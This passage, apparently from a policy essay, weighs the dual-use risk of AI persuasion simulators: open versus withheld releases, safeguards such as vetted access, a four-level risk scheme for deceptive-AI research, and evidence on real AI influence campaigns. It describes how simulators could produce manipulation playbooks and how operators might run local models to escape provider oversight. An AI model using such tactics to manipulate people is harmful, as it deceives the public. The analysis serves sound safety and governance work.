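Moore and colleagues made the opposite choice with PersuasionTrace. They released all their data and code, put a demonstration of their Bayesian target online, and used the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse software for almost any purpose. They acknowledge that a more faithful target could help people "optimize more effective manipulation". They recommend that anyone who uses it for optimisation limit the allowed strategies, keep humans in charge, and test for deception and exploitation, though the licence doesn't require any of this.

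Among released systems, PersuasionTrace had the strongest case for secrecy, because its creators did the most to match how people change their minds. It is still of limited use to an attacker. The Bayesian target covers 27 propositions, with an average of between three and four related beliefs each, and Moore and colleagues have not shown that a persuader trained on it would be better at persuading people. Open release also lets other researchers check the finding that ordinary prompted targets reward the wrong tactics, a useful warning for the field. On balance, the release seems defensible, but the case would be weaker for a version that covered thousands of topics and predicted people's reactions accurately.

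The IO Factory team appears to have published the method without the software. The paper explains the campaign's phases and the formula for changing opinions. Olejnik describes the system as a tool for threat analysts and for red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and announces no public release. The team hopes to develop it into shared research infrastructure with common test scenarios, so it will have to decide who can use it. Since the main runs used a model that anyone can download, an outsider with enough computing power could probably build something similar from the description.

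### Safeguards

One common precaution is to use a fictional setting, as Nasim and colleagues and the organisers of Capture the Narrative did. Nobody can copy a post about Kingston's election into a real election. But a tactic that doesn't depend on the topic will carry over to a real setting. The fiction also makes the simulation less realistic, because simulated citizens have no history with invented politicians, whereas real people have held opinions about their own country's politicians for years. A fictional setting works best for research on coordination or detection, where the topic matters least.

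Researchers can also report only aggregate results. They might state that a platform change reduced the spread of a campaign by a third, without printing the messages or ranking the tactics. Other researchers then have less to check, so a journal could ask an independent reviewer to examine the full records privately. Aggregate reporting protects the list of tactics better than it protects the method, because a reader with a similar simulator can repeat the search.

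Vetted access is stronger. Schroeder and colleagues suggest secure environments where approved researchers could analyse data on influence campaigns, and a simulator could run in one too. Approved teams could submit a defence and receive the results without being able to download the operators. But somebody would have to decide whom to approve. Platforms might prefer researchers who don't embarrass them, and governments run influence operations themselves.

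Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, offer a way to decide which projects need such measures. They propose four levels of risk for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The level depends on what the research would make possible, whatever the researchers intend. Evaluators score a project from 1 to 4 on each of five questions:

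- How many basic ethical principles could misuse violate?
- How severe could the harm be?
- Could anyone reverse it?
- How many people could it affect?
- Would it fall mainly on vulnerable people?

The highest of the five scores sets the level, and each level adds to the safeguards of the one below. At level 2, researchers keep sensitive methods separate from their public code and record who gains access to them. At level 3, they must develop ways to detect and counter any deceptive capability they create, and publish these defences whenever they disclose the capability. At level 4, only named, vetted people see the full method, outside auditors check its security, and researchers leave critical details out of their publications.

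This scheme fits the fidelity dilemma well. Starace and colleagues found that in borderline cases they had been asking whether a deceptive technique would work in the real world, and they recommend using that question to choose between two levels. A crude simulator whose tactics work only on its own agents could therefore stay at a low level, while one validated against people would move up. The number of people affected might be enough to put a realistic simulator of a national campaign at level 4. Teams would need to reassess their simulator after each improvement, rather than once at the start.

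Requiring researchers to develop defences alongside attacks is sensible, but the defences may be less effective. A team might find a tactic that works on most people and a correction that works on only a few. Publishing both would then help attackers more than defenders. Researchers in that position should tell the affected platforms first and delay publication, as security researchers often do when they find a software flaw.

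For now, nobody has to follow any of this. Starace and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans certain harmful uses of deceptive AI but exempts systems developed solely for research. US review boards aren't supposed to weigh the long-range effects of a study's findings, so even a careful board might never discuss the risk of a playbook. Universities, funders and journals could ask what a team plans to do with its highest-scoring tactics. The most dangerous product of a simulation is probably a tuned operator or a ranked list of tactics that somebody has checked against people. Researchers can keep those private and still publish the simulator's design, its errors and how well the defences worked.

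### How much would a playbook be worth?

A sceptic could reply that a manipulation playbook may be of little use, because AI persuasion has so far had little visible effect outside experiments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the evidence that AI systems out-persuade expert humans "definitive", but most of the influence operations that investigators have caught using AI reached few people.

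OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that OpenAI banned. One group wrote comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The other criticised American tariffs and was connected to accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no evidence that the data centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Most of that campaign's posts got little or no visible engagement.

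CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI isn't a neutral party on these campaigns, because it has sought money to build data centres. But CyberScoop also saw little evidence that the campaigns got much attention outside their own networks. OpenAI's finding that the campaign achieved little is somewhat more believable because a company that wanted to discredit opposition to data centres would have a reason to exaggerate foreign influence.

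In a February 2026 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. It concluded that AI use did not appear to be the decisive factor. This fits the suggestion that getting attention is harder than persuading people who are already listening. A playbook of persuasive messages would do little for a campaign whose posts nobody reads. A simulator could score messages by reach instead, but reach depends on a platform's recommendation system and on who already follows an account, and simulators represent both crudely.

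However, the campaigns we know about may not be typical. *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that serious operators would avoid services such as ChatGPT, where the company can see what they are doing and shut them down, and would run a model on their own computers instead. Threat reports from AI companies would then mostly describe careless operators. This is plausible, but a successful campaign would still have to appear on a platform, where other investigators could find it. Graphika, which studies campaigns on the platforms, also found mostly low-quality content.

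The weakness of current campaigns also doesn't show that a playbook would be harmless, because operators who produce clumsy content have the most to gain from somebody else's testing. Current evidence suggests that a playbook from today's simulators would add little to the danger, but it supports much weaker conclusions about a playbook from a well-validated simulator. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, covert persuasion by a chatbot had very little effect. That gives some further reassurance, but nobody had tuned that chatbot through thousands of trials.

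Live experiments can produce playbooks too. The Zurich researchers' draft, for example, described a method for selecting replies and reported its results with real people. Experiments with consent raise the same problem. In the AI Security Institute's research, which involved almost 77,000 people, further training made AI systems up to 51 percent more persuasive. Such results are a better guide to what works on people than anything from the simulators described here.

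Attackers could also run live tests. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could try huge numbers of small variations on real users and spread whichever did best. An operator willing to do this doesn't need a realistic simulator, though a private one would let them discard bad ideas without risking their accounts.

Moving research from live platforms to simulations changes the risk more than it removes it. A live experiment usually tests a handful of tactics, and its results apply fairly directly to people. A simulator can rank thousands of tactics, but the ranking is of little use until somebody has checked it against human responses. Researchers need that check to make their evidence credible, so they should decide at that point who gets to see the tactics.
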